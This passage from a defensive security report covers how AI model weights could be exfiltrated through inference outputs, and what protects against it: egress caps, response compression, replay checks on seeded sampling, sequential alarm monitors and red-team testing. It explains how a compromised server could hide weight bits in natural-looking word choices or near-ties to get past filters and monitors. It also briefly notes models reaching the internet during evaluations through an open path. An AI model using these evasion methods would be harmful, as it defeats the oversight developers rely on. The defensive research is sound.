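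The times in the last column are for a damaged model, because 32-fold compression is slightly more than the 28-fold compression that lowered the small model's score by 8 points. In the table, the chance of detection stays the same however many accounts the attacker uses, although 200,000 fake accounts should be easier to find than 200. The attacker also has to run the clustering on the hijacked server, where someone might notice the extra computation.

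Adding one image a day speeds up the theft by a factor of 51, more than the compression does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the language model from the systems that produce images and speech. If only text can leave the language model's servers, a product can offer images without speeding up theft of the language model's weights. The image generator's own weights would still be exposed to the larger outflow of data.

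The researchers also tested three ways of changing the weights. One was extra training to make the weights look more random, but this made them only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. Another method regularly transforms the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The researchers found a way to undo this for a single layer, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.

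The most promising was a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. Computing it for one layer took a tenth of a second. It survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, but that is far fewer than the billion used to repair the compressed model, and nobody tried to remove the watermark on purpose. A watermark could help a developer recognise a stolen copy and find out which data centre it came from, though it can't stop a theft.

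### How small a developer can make the answers

The defender can use compression too. If legitimate answers take up less space, the developer can set a lower cap without turning customers away. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) compresses answers using a small open model. The inference server and a machine outside the protected area, such as the proxy, would both run a copy. The small model predicts each next token, and the server sends only the information needed to confirm or correct the prediction. Sending a token to which the small model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/128 takes seven. Without prediction, picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits.

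In tests on real chatbot conversations, the small model compressed the text to 0.18 of its size when coded as tokens without prediction. The researchers then trained adapters, small add-ons that specialise the model in one topic, such as computer code or creative writing. With the right adapter, the ratio fell to 0.09. A program that chose the adapter from the prompt alone picked the right topic only 55 percent of the time, but the ratio was still 0.10 because even the wrong adapters helped.

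A 1,000-word summary takes about 6 kilobytes as ordinary text and 2.8 kilobytes as token numbers. Compressing the token numbers at a ratio of 0.10 would reduce it to about 0.28 kilobytes, 21 times smaller than the ordinary text. The gain is closer to sevenfold for a service that already uses gzip, a common compression program that shrinks most text to about a third of its size. A service that sent 1,000 GB of uncompressed text a day would still need to send about 47 GB a day, more than 300 times RAND's SL4 cap for a 1 TB model.

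A thief can cancel out most of this gain by compressing the weights. The next table assumes a 1 TB model stored at 16 bits per weight, a cap equal to the legitimate traffic, and a thief who can use the entire cap.

| | Thief takes the full weights | Thief compresses them 14-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer sends plain text, 1,000 GB a day | 1 day | 1.7 hours |
| Developer compresses the text 21-fold | 21 days | 1.5 days |

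Compression also helps the developer less if the thief already had to hide data in natural-looking text. Brown and colleagues estimate that such text can hide up to 5 bits per word. A compressed answer takes only about 2.3 bits per word, but a thief who controls the server could use nearly all of them, because almost any string of bits will decode into some text. Compression then only halves the thief's rate. A developer shouldn't assume both that compression cuts traffic 21-fold and that the thief can use only a tenth of what remains.

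Compressing text this way requires both copies of the small model to calculate exactly the same probabilities, but different hardware produces tiny rounding differences. One mismatch can garble everything that follows. Rinberg and colleagues restart the encoding at regular intervals so that an error spoils only one block, but they consider the problem unsolved.

A developer can further reduce the amount of data sent out by changing the text itself. On competition maths problems, the researchers asked the large model to rewrite its solutions as briefly as possible. The rewrites were about a quarter as long, and their compressed size was roughly half that of the originals. Choosing the versions that compressed best didn't reduce accuracy. However, the researchers didn't measure clarity or completeness, and a lawyer, for example, might need the explanation that the model left out.

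### A gateway that gets ten yes-or-no answers

The most extreme design in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* keeps all of the strong model's text inside the protected area. A weaker gateway model outside writes an answer, then asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. The strong model replies with ten bits, and the gateway revises its answer. The strong side can run its own copy of the gateway model to reproduce the questions, so they don't have to cross the boundary. At ten bits per exchange, RAND's SL4 cap for a 1 TB model would cover about 110 million exchanges a day, enough for a large public product.

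The experiment used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the gateway and Claude Opus 4.5 as the strong model. To find out how much of the improvement came from Opus, the researchers repeated the experiment with Haiku answering its own questions. The table covers only problems that Opus could solve and Haiku at first could not.

| Task | Problems | Solved after Haiku rechecked its own work | Solved with Opus's ten answers | Difference in percentage points |
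|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | +4.2 |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% | −1.1 |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% | +9.2 |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% | +5.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% | −3.9 |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% | +1.5 |
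| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% | +1.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the rechecking, which needs no strong model and sends nothing out of the protected area. Opus's answers made the clearest difference in geometry. The paper's highest figure, 72 percent, comes from only 12 number theory problems and varied widely between runs. Opus had answered yes to every question in 31 percent of the problems that Haiku corrected.

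Haiku did better when Opus also wrote the questions, solving 51.5 percent of the Python problems and 13.1 percent of the expert questions. But Haiku couldn't have predicted Opus's questions, so a real system would have to send them across the boundary too, which would take far more than ten bits. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains.

The researchers also helped Opus by giving it the correct answer to each problem, which it wouldn't have in a real product. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a strong model that is wrong can mislead the weaker one.

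The tests covered only tasks whose answers a program or answer key can check, so the results may not carry over to summarising contracts. If Haiku overlooks a penalty clause, it probably won't ask about it, and it can't learn of the clause from any of Opus's ten answers.

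## Checking that outgoing text came from the model

An egress cap counts every outgoing byte as if it could be part of the weights. If a developer could show that most outgoing replies are exactly what the model would have written, it could send much more text at the same risk.

Suppose an attacker controls the inference server and an accomplice has an ordinary account with the contract tool. The accomplice asks for summaries, and the server returns readable ones whose wording encodes a few bits of the weights. Each reply passes the proxy's matching rule because it answers an open request, and it is also plain text within the size limit.

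### Why filters miss hidden data

The server could hide data in a summary with a simple code, writing "must" for a 0 and "shall" for a 1 wherever either word would fit. A filter that looks for file fragments or long strings of random characters would not detect this.

A better filter uses the model's own probabilities to flag text that the model would be unlikely to write. This catches an attacker who picks tokens from the whole vocabulary, because the result is gibberish. But an honest server draws each token using random numbers, and a careful attacker can get past the filter by replacing those numbers with bits of the encrypted weights, which look random. The output still follows the model's probabilities, and an accomplice who knows those probabilities can recover the bits. Cryptographers proved in 2002 that some method of this kind can get past any efficient filter, as long as basic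 cryptography is sound.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, show that a filter based on average probability is easy to fool. They compressed a model to four bits per weight, then adjusted its temperature until its text was as improbable on average as the original model's. A detector that relied on this average then did little better than chance.

### Replaying a secret sample of replies

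In November 2025, Rinberg and colleagues proposed checking the random numbers as well as the text. A server normally generates these numbers from a seed, so anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can calculate which token it should have chosen. The check works like this:

1. The proxy logs the prompt, the reply and the seed, along with the versions of the model and software.
2. A secret random draw selects some of the logged replies.
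3. An isolated verification server, with its own copy of the weights, runs each selected prompt and reply through the model in one pass. This produces the logits for every position in the reply.
4. The verification server recreates the random numbers from the seed and scores each token by how likely an honest server would have been to produce it.
5. The security team investigates large discrepancies.

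The verification server reads the reply that the customer received instead of writing its own, because one different word in a new reply would change everything after it. Reading is also typically three to five times as fast as writing, because the server can process all the tokens in parallel.

The choice of which replies to check must be secret so that the attacker can't hide data only in the unchecked ones. If 1 percent of replies contain hidden data, 460 random samples have a 99 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^460), however many replies the service sends. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that one graphics processor could check the work of about 200,000 others. This assumes that the check can detect an altered reply, which proved difficult in later tests.

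A cryptographic proof of each reply would remove the need for a trusted verification server, but it takes far too long to produce. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), running Llama-2-70B once in a provable form and proving a sample of the calculation took about 13.9 hours.

### Seeded sampling with three tokens

Suppose the model has written "The tenant" and only three tokens could come next. Many servers choose between them with a method called Gumbel-max sampling. The server uses the seed to generate a random number g for each token and picks the token with the highest total:

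total_i = z_i / T + g_i

Here z is the logit and T is the temperature. The random numbers follow a distribution that makes the server choose each token with exactly its probability. At a temperature of 1, the logits below give "must" a probability of 57 percent, "shall" 35 percent and "may" 8 percent. The table shows the totals for two seeds.

| Token | Logit | Random number, seed A | Total, seed A | Random number, seed B | Total, seed B |
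|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| must | 2.0 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| shall | 1.5 | 1.90 | 3.40 | 0.79 | 2.29 |
| may | 0.0 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With seed A, "shall" wins by 1.20, so if the reply contains "must", the server probably didn't follow the seed. With seed B, "must" wins by only 0.01, so a tiny error in the logits could change the result.

Such errors occur because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on its hardware and on how many requests it is processing together. If rounding changes the first two logits to 1.99 and 1.51, seed B selects "shall" by 2.30 to 2.29. An honest server could have written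 either word, so the verification server has to accept both.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, use the logarithm of this likelihood as the score:

likelihood = Φ(−Δ / (σ√2))

Δ is the gap between the expected token's total and the reply token's total, σ is the assumed size of the errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.1, the likelihood is 47 percent for "shall" with seed B and about one in 10^17 for "must" with seed A.

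### How many bits a reply can carry

If the verification server would accept k different tokens at some position, the attacker can use that position to send one of k messages. That is at most log₂ k bits. A whole reply can therefore carry at most

log₂ k₁ + log₂ k₂ + … + log₂ k_n

bits, where n is the number of tokens. A position with one acceptable token carries nothing, and a position with two carries one bit. If the attacker could choose freely from a vocabulary of 100,000, each position would carry about 17 bits.

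Rinberg and colleagues found that only about 2 percent of positions allowed more than one token, and those usually allowed two. If each of those positions allowed exactly two, the average would be 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 bits per token. A 1,000-word summary has about 1,300 tokens, so it could carry about 26 bits instead of 22,000.

An attacker could try to raise the average by generating many versions of a reply and sending the one with the most near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues prove that this gains little if the random number for each token depends on the text before it, the accomplice doesn't know the seed, and the server has time for only a limited number of attempts.

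### Results on four open models

Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They took 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and generated up to 500 tokens for each.

The likelihood score alone wasn't reliable enough, because on the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1 percent of honest tokens received the worst possible score. The researchers also looked at how highly the model had ranked each token before the random numbers were applied. They call a token with a good score safe. A token with a bad score is suspicious if it ranked near the top, for example among the first eight, and dangerous if it ranked lower. The bound allows for suspicious tokens, each of which can carry at most three bits (log₂ 8) when the cutoff is eight.

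On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this limited the leak to about 0.085 bits per token, less than 0.5 percent of what freely chosen tokens could carry, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. The check wrongly marked fewer than 0.01 percent of honest tokens as dangerous. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) interpret the results the same way, rounding the leak up to 0.1 bits per token.

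The false-positive rate applies to each token, and a reply contains many tokens. At a rate of 0.01 percent, an honest 500-token reply has nearly a 5 percent chance of containing at least one dangerous token.

The 200-fold slowdown is also relative to a thief who sends gibberish, which a simple filter would stop. Brown and colleagues estimate that natural-looking text can carry 5 bits per word, which is about 3.8 bits per token. Compared with that rate, the check slows a theft about 45-fold. But 0.085 bits per token is the most any attack could get past the check, and a real attack would probably carry less.

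### Finding bugs with the same check

A developer may want to replay its model's answers even if it isn't worried about theft. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had kept its servers from choosing the most likely tokens. It went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether replaying can find such faults. They ran three open models in nine configurations each, with about a million tokens per configuration, and averaged the gap between expected and actual tokens. When the verification server used the same seed, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a model compressed to four bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, compressing the model's working memory to eight bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

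The method became less sensitive when the researchers accepted several types of hardware as honest. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap could no longer distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, although it could when the verification server used the same hardware and software as the inference server. This suggests that a developer should match the two servers closely. But if both run the same software, an attacker may be able to use one bug to take over both, so the verification server should at least have a separate team and separate credentials.

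Karvonen and colleagues also propose comparing short fingerprints of the model's activations. This method identifies a four-bit model from just two tokens and doesn't require the seed, but it wouldn't catch a thief who hides data in word choices, because the thief can run the real model on the altered text and get valid fingerprints.

### Prompts that create near-ties

An accomplice can send unusual prompts. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, looked for prompts that leave the model with many almost equally likely next tokens. Asking for one-word answers didn't help on the smaller models, which fell back on their most likely words. Asking for lists of unrelated items and invented syllables worked better. The most effective prompts asked for blocks of random characters or mixtures of alphabets.

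| Model | Ordinary prompts: bits per token | Ordinary prompts: slowdown | Random characters: bits per token | Random characters: slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.085 | 201-fold | 0.160 | 106-fold |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.067 | 254-fold | 0.146 | 117-fold |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.068 | 252-fold | 0.183 | 93-fold |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.093 | 186-fold | 0.167 | 104-fold |
| Qwen3 30B (mixture of experts) | 0.119 | 146-fold | 0.286 | 60-fold |
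| Qwen3 32B | 0.070 | 248-fold | 0.145 | 118-fold |

The results for ordinary prompts broadly confirm the original experiment, although two models show less than a 200-fold slowdown. With the best prompts, the possible leak roughly doubled. Like the original figures, these are upper limits, and Kezins did not send any hidden data.

Even random text depends mostly on the seed. In an informal test, the scheme's designers gave Llama 3.3 70B a list of 99 random numbers and asked it for one more at temperature 0. Ten attempts produced only two different numbers.

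Kezins recommends adjusting the check's tolerance to how uncertain the model is at each position. A developer could also look at the prompts. Nobody needs a contract tool to produce thousands of blocks of random characters, so an account that keeps asking for them is worth investigating.

### When to raise the alarm

Rinberg and colleagues let each developer decide how many odd tokens should trigger an investigation. The simplest rule is to raise the alarm at the first dangerous token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this rule on four open models, using sequences of 250 replies. The rule raised a false alarm in at least 98 percent of the honest sequences.

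The rule also completely missed attacks in which the server doesn't know the seed and hides data by choosing among the tokens the model ranks highest. Many of the server's choices don't match the seed, but because they rank highly, the check classifies them as suspicious, never dangerous.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead add up weak evidence from many replies. Their monitor looks for replies in which a token differs from the expected one despite a wide gap between the two best totals, since rounding seldom explains that. It starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it after each reply by

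1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. q is an upper estimate of how often mismatches occur in honest replies, and λ controls how strongly the monitor reacts. Suppose q is 5 percent and λ is 2. A reply with a mismatch then multiplies the value by 2.9, and one without multiplies it by 0.9. For an honest server, the average factor is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the value doesn't tend to grow. If an attack causes mismatches in half of all replies, the value passes 200 after about 11 replies.

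A value that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 0.5 percent chance of ever reaching 200, the point at which the monitor raises the alarm. There is a further 0.5 percent chance that q is too low, so the risk of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs. The real monitor averages seven such values, each for a different gap, and adjusts λ based on earlier replies.

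In the tests, the monitor raised no false alarms and detected every attack in which the attacker didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can limit the hidden data to near-ties and have the server follow the seed everywhere else. The researchers tested three versions of this attack, which hid different amounts of data.

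| Model | Honest replies with at least one mismatch | Hidden bits per token | Attacks detected within 250 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 0.007 / 0.018 / 0.036 | 0% / 46% / 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79% | 0.010 / 0.026 / 0.047 | 6% / 100% / 100% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 87% | 0.010 / 0.024 / 0.046 | 0% / 0% / 2% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 75% | 0.007 / 0.017 / 0.030 | 0% / 0% / 0% |

The last two models are mixture-of-experts models, and their honest replies contained more mismatches with wide gaps, which made the attacker harder to detect. One possible explanation is that a small rounding error can send a token to a different expert and change the logits considerably. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues consider this plausible but point out that four models are too few to establish the cause. Since many large models use this design, a developer should measure its own model's noise before relying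 on such a monitor.

The guarantee against false alarms applies only while the model, hardware, software and mix of prompts stay as they were during calibration. The developer must also be sure that no attacker controlled the server then. Every reply in the attack sequences contained hidden data, but a thief who used one reply in a hundred, or spread the replies over many accounts, would leave weaker evidence in each sequence. A developer could run separate monitors for accounts, groups of linked accounts and individual servers, but would have to divide the permitted false alarms among them.

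### From bits per token to theft time

The next table applies these rates to a 1 TB model and a service that sends 1,000 GB of text a day, or about 220 billion tokens. The last column assumes that the thief first compresses the weights 14-fold.

| What the thief can hide | Bits per token | Full weights | Compressed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything, with no check | 17 | 2 days | 4 hours |
| Data in natural-looking text, with no replay | 3.8 | 10 days | 17 hours |
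| The most the check allows, with random-character prompts | 0.286 | 4 months | 9 days |
| The most the check allows, in the original experiment | 0.085 | 14 months | 1 month |
| The fastest leak that the monitor usually missed | 0.046 | 2 years | 8 weeks |

If the accomplices received only 1 percent of the service's replies instead of all of them, each theft would take 100 times as long. But a larger service leaks faster. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 graphics processors that each write 2,000 tokens a second, about 160 times as much text as in this table. At 0.1 bits per token, the cluster could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in less than three days. A developer therefore still needs to limit total outgoing text and how much any group of accounts can receive.

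### What the attacker must not control

The check fails if the attacker can choose the seed, because they could try many seeds and encode data in their choice while every token still matched. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (2026) also shows that tampering with the random numbers can steer a model's output without changing the model. The proxy should therefore generate the seed itself. Under its policy, the contract tool already rejects seeds from customers.

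Keeping the seed secret from the inference server would be better still, because the monitor caught every attack by a server that didn't know the seed. But the server normally needs the seed to choose tokens, so Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suggest moving that step to an isolated component. The server would send this component its most likely tokens and their logits, and the component would return the chosen token. Cankaya and colleagues discuss a similar exchange and estimate that it would add only microseconds to the time needed to compute each token, which is about 30 milliseconds.

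Withholding log-probabilities from customers also helps here. In the attacks that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues built, the accomplice needs the log-probabilities to decode the hidden data. Without them, the accomplice would have to use a code that carries less data or calculate the probabilities with a similar model, and a distilled copy might be good enough.

The proxy's log has to be complete and protected against changes, which conflicts with the contract tool's policy of keeping customers' text out of the log. As a compromise, the proxy could select the sample itself after each reply arrives, and encrypt and later delete only that text, as it does for flagged requests. This exposes less text but leaves investigators with less to examine if the monitor later raises an alarm.

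The verification server holds another full copy of the weights. Unlike the inference server, it only has to send out scores, so the developer can give it a very low egress limit or almost no network connection.

Replaying the text also can't reveal data hidden in other features of the traffic. The proxy sends equal blocks at regular times, which limits signals in the timing, but the server could still cut replies off at chosen points and blame hardware faults. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that faked failures at a normal rate would carry only about 1,000 bits a day from their large cluster. Encrypted blocks of reasoning are a more serious gap, because encrypted weights look like encrypted reasoning. If a provider returns such blocks to customers, the proxy should record the text for the check and then do the encryption itself.

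The check has not been tested with some common ways of running a model. Many providers use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which could give a thief more freedom. Rinberg and colleagues tried prompts of up to 12,000 tokens and found that the check became slightly weaker as prompts got longer. The contract tool accepts longer inputs than they tested, up to 200,000 bytes, or roughly 44,000 tokens.

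### Removing the rounding differences

If the inference server always added numbers in the same order, the verification server could reproduce every token exactly. Any mismatch would then be evidence of a fault or an attack, and an attacker couldn't hide data in near-ties. The developer would still need the log, the trusted seed and the verification server.

Thinking Machines showed in 2025 that a server can do this on fixed hardware, although Rinberg and colleagues put the overhead at about 60 percent. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek has since released software that does the same for a large production model, supposedly with little loss of speed. The verification server would need the same hardware or an exact simulation of it, along with a record of the software version and how the inference server grouped its requests.

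Researchers have also proposed replaying a model's output to verify international agreements on AI. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, an inspector picks random outputs from a data centre, and the operator must show that a permitted computation predicts them well. Better predictions leave less room for the outputs to carry the results of a secret project.

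Karvonen and colleagues have published a version of the method that works with vLLM, so developers can already try it. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both original papers and the 2026 work on alarms, but none of this work reports that a leading developer uses the check on its customers' traffic.

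## Testing the design and judging a developer's claims

A proxy, an egress limit and a replay check protect the weights only if they work on the machines customers are using today. A developer can test this by attacking its own system. It should write down beforehand what counts as a pass, or the team that built the system may explain away whatever the testers find.

### Who should test, and with what access

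RAND calls for an outside review and a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, from SL2 upward. At SL3, it also calls for the developer's own security staff to test continuously, with special attention to the interface to the weights. The developer should also hire an elite, well-funded outside team and show it the design and the code. This team gets employee credentials so that it can act as a dishonest insider, and any further access it needs to test other parts of the system.

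Giving testers access to the code is realistic, because RAND assumes at SL3 that some attackers have spent more time studying the system than its developers have. It also makes a test that finds nothing more informative, because the testers were more likely to find a hole if there was one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a design has a serious hole, and the testers find nothing. If they had a 30 percent chance of finding such a hole, the reader should still put the risk at about 41 percent. If they had a 90 percent chance, the risk falls to about 9 percent.

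Outside testers are a risk themselves, and RAND's SL4 measures bar third parties from accessing the weights. A developer can instead give testers a replica that runs the same software with random numbers in place of the weights. The results apply to the real system only if the replica matches it. RAND's SL3 measures include a "gold image", a read-only reference copy of the software that protects the weights, and the developer can check the match by comparing both systems with it.

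### Routes, requests and roles

The testers first look for routes around the proxy. They try to reach the inference server from the internet, an office laptop, an application's machine and the monitoring network, and to connect out from it. Such routes often exist by accident. The Record describes how Anthropic's models reached the internet during evaluations through a path someone had unintentionally left open. RAND cites a hack of the Sands hotel company that began on a poorly protected test server.

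A scan can miss a route that is open only some of the time, so the testers also compare the proxy's log with the server's. If the proxy forwarded 1,000,000 requests and the server answered 1,000,412, at least 412 requests arrived another way. The design passes if only the proxy can connect to the server, the server can't open a connection to anything outside, and every request number in the server's log also appears in the proxy's.

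The testers next send malformed and oversized requests. The contract tool may send up to 200,000 bytes of text, so they send 200,001. They set `max_tokens` to 2,001, to −1 and to a word, include the field twice, and add fields that the policy doesn't list. A program called a fuzzer can generate millions of such variations. The proxy passes if it keeps running, forwards no invalid requests and refuses each one with the same fixed message. The testers also replace the inference server with a fake one that sends overlong replies, late replies and second replies to the same request. The proxy must keep the extra text, late replies and duplicates from reaching the application.

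The third test covers forbidden operations. If seven groups use the model and the system has ten operations, there are 70 combinations of group and operation, and the testers can try them all. Each permitted operation should work, and the system should refuse and log the rest. The testers should also try to change a policy without the required second approval. RAND warns about features that force a change through and about ways of editing files directly.

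Operations that are each permitted can still be dangerous in combination. Thiergart and colleagues call exploiting this a composition attack and note that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it. To test for it, the developer can put a matrix of random numbers in the replica and give the testers an interpretability researcher's account. If the account has an export limit of 17 MB a month, the testers should recover no more than 17 MB of the matrix per month.

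### Sending dummy weights out

For the fourth test, the developer places a large file of random data beside the weights, with the same permissions, and keeps a copy to recognise any part that gets out. The testers start with control of the inference server and try to send the file out through replies, logs, error reports, backups and any other route they can find. They should encrypt it first, as a thief would. Otherwise, the monitoring software may raise an alarm only because it recognises the file.

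RAND includes two versions of this test, both at SL4. In the automated version, sometimes called blue-dye testing, software inside the protected area keeps trying to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. In the manual version, people start at the server and look for routes that the software wouldn't try. Developers aiming for SL3 would benefit from the automated test too, because routes can open and close. If a firewall mistake lasts one day, a test on one random day a year has a 1 in 365 chance of catching it. An hourly test would run about 24 times that day.

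A design passes only if both its limit and its alarm work. Suppose the limit is 137 MB a day, RAND's SL4 rate for a 1 TB model, and the developer expects an alarm within four hours. If 130 MB gets out in a day but the alarm takes 20 hours to go off, the limit has worked but the monitoring has failed.

### Assuming that a layer has failed

At SL3 RAND requires two independent security layers, each of which should keep the weights safe even if an attacker has completely defeated the other. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, RAND counts the whole system as having failed. SL4 requires four layers. For the fifth test, the developer can simulate a failure by giving the testers what an attacker would have gained:

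| What has failed | What the testers start with | What they must still be unable to do |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy | Administrator access to the proxy | Call any server operation except text generation, or exceed the egress limit |
| The inference software | Their own code on the inference server | Send out more data than the egress limit allows |
| The egress limit | A connection with no cap, and control of the contract tool | Run code on the inference server or read the weight file |
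| A staff account | One security engineer's login | Change a policy or copy the weights without a second person |

Two layers that look independent can fail together if they share an administrator. If each has a 5 percent chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, the chance of both failing is 0.25 percent. If one administrator's account controls both and an attacker has a 3 percent chance of hijacking it, the chance of both failing is at least 3 percent, 12 times as high. The testers should therefore list the accounts, software and suppliers that the layers have in common.

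Hardware also needs testing. Thiergart and colleagues recommend testing a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host computer can't read the chips' protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned code.

### Rehearsing shutdown and breakglass access

The sixth test is to rehearse an emergency disconnection. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six other agencies, recommends having a way to cut all inbound connections to a model in a major incident. To stop a theft, the developer must also cut outgoing connections. At one gigabit per second, 7.5 GB can leave during each minute of delay.

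The developer should time the shutdown rehearsal from the decision to shut down until the last byte leaves. The rehearsal passes if traffic stops within the planned time, the key server stops releasing the weight key, and servers that already hold decrypted weights shut down. Staff then have to restore the service from approved software without giving anyone extra permissions. Rehearsing at one site at a time limits the disruption for customers.

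Breakglass (emergency) access should be tested separately. Experts told RAND that some people in operations or legal departments have it for all of a company's encryption keys, and RAND notes that some of these departments are easier to attack because their staff are less technical. The developer should list every account with this access and use each one in a drill. The drill passes if a named person responds to the resulting alert, the access expires automatically, and no single account can copy the weights.

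### Signs that the design is decaying

A system that passes all six tests in January may fail them by June, because teams add features, work around delays and forget to clean up. Most of this leaves traces that a developer can track weekly.

| Sign | Where it shows up | What should prompt an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| New fields without review | Field names in the proxy's log, compared with the approved policy | Any accepted field with no recorded approval |
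| Exceptions that become permanent | The list of exceptions, with start and expiry dates | A rising average age, or repeated extensions |
| Direct connections for speed | Firewall changes, and request numbers missing from the proxy's log | Any caller other than the proxy |
| Forgotten copies of the weights | Storage scans, and requests to the key server | A very large file or a key request from a machine that isn't in the inventory |
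| Alerts that nobody reads | Time from each alert to the first human response | Slower responses, or staff closing many alerts at once |

A scan for forgotten copies of the weights should look for any unexplained file big enough to hold a usable version of the model. Searching only for the exact weight file would miss compressed copies, because they have different fingerprints.

An absence of logged refusals can also be a bad sign. If the proxy normally refuses a few hundred requests a day and the log shows none, the logging may have broken. To detect this, a developer can send one forbidden request every hour and raise an alarm if the refusal doesn't appear in the log.

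Strict monitoring can also weaken over time. At SL4, RAND wants every communication to match a short list of known behaviours. When staff investigate an unfamiliar behaviour and find it harmless, they add it to the list. If they do this too readily, the list grows until almost anything matches, so the developer should track its length and remove unused entries.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, but it doesn't specify an interface. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives the details. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August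 2026.

Appendix 4.3 of the Code covers interfaces to weights that the developer has not published. Companies that sign the Code commit to four measures:

- They authorise only the software and people that need access, enforce this with multi-factor authentication and check it at least every six months.
- A security team thoroughly reviews any software interface with access to the weights, or the company uses its strictest automated review.
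- They reduce the risk of theft by "hardening interfaces with access to model parameters, using methods such as output rate limiting".
- They limit how many people can reach the weights through an interface without such hardening.

This is close to RAND's SL3, but the appendix gives no figure for the rate limit or the number of people. A company could claim to have a rate limit even if it let the whole model out in a day. The Code also calls for a register of everywhere the company stores weights, frequent red-teaming (simulated attacks) and bug bounties for public systems. It calls for outside security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, so a company with a strong security team could skip them.

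The Code, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes an outside attacker as a non-state group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion. Following the Code is therefore poor evidence that a developer could keep out a leading intelligence agency.

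Companies that sign also agree to report a serious security breach involving their model, including theft of the weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that the model was involved. They publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, where this is necessary to manage the risk, and may remove details that would weaken security or reveal commercial secrets.

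The American guidance advises readers to "harden interfaces for accessing model weights" and to "ensure APIs return only the minimal data required for the task". The second recommendation supports leaving log-probabilities out of a public API. The guidance is meant for organisations that run models developed by someone else, and NSA (2024) names owners of national security systems and defence companies as the intended users. A frontier developer serving its own model is outside that audience, although the advice still suits it. The September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI deals with distillation.

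Other documents are also voluntary. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is meant to contribute to a global standard for basic security. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists controls for deployed weights, such as encryption and role-based access. RAND stresses that its five security levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme.

The SL5 draft has no legal force either. It builds on a catalogue of controls from the American standards agency NIST, one of which calls for regular exfiltration tests. The draft includes that control but lets each organisation choose how often to test. It is meant to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the team behind the draft is now building prototypes of SL5 data centres in coordination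 with frontier developers.

A company can make a promise binding by putting it in a contract, as AWS did for its Nitro servers. A customer of an AI developer could ask for a similar clause about who can access the weights.

### What developers disclose, and who has checked it

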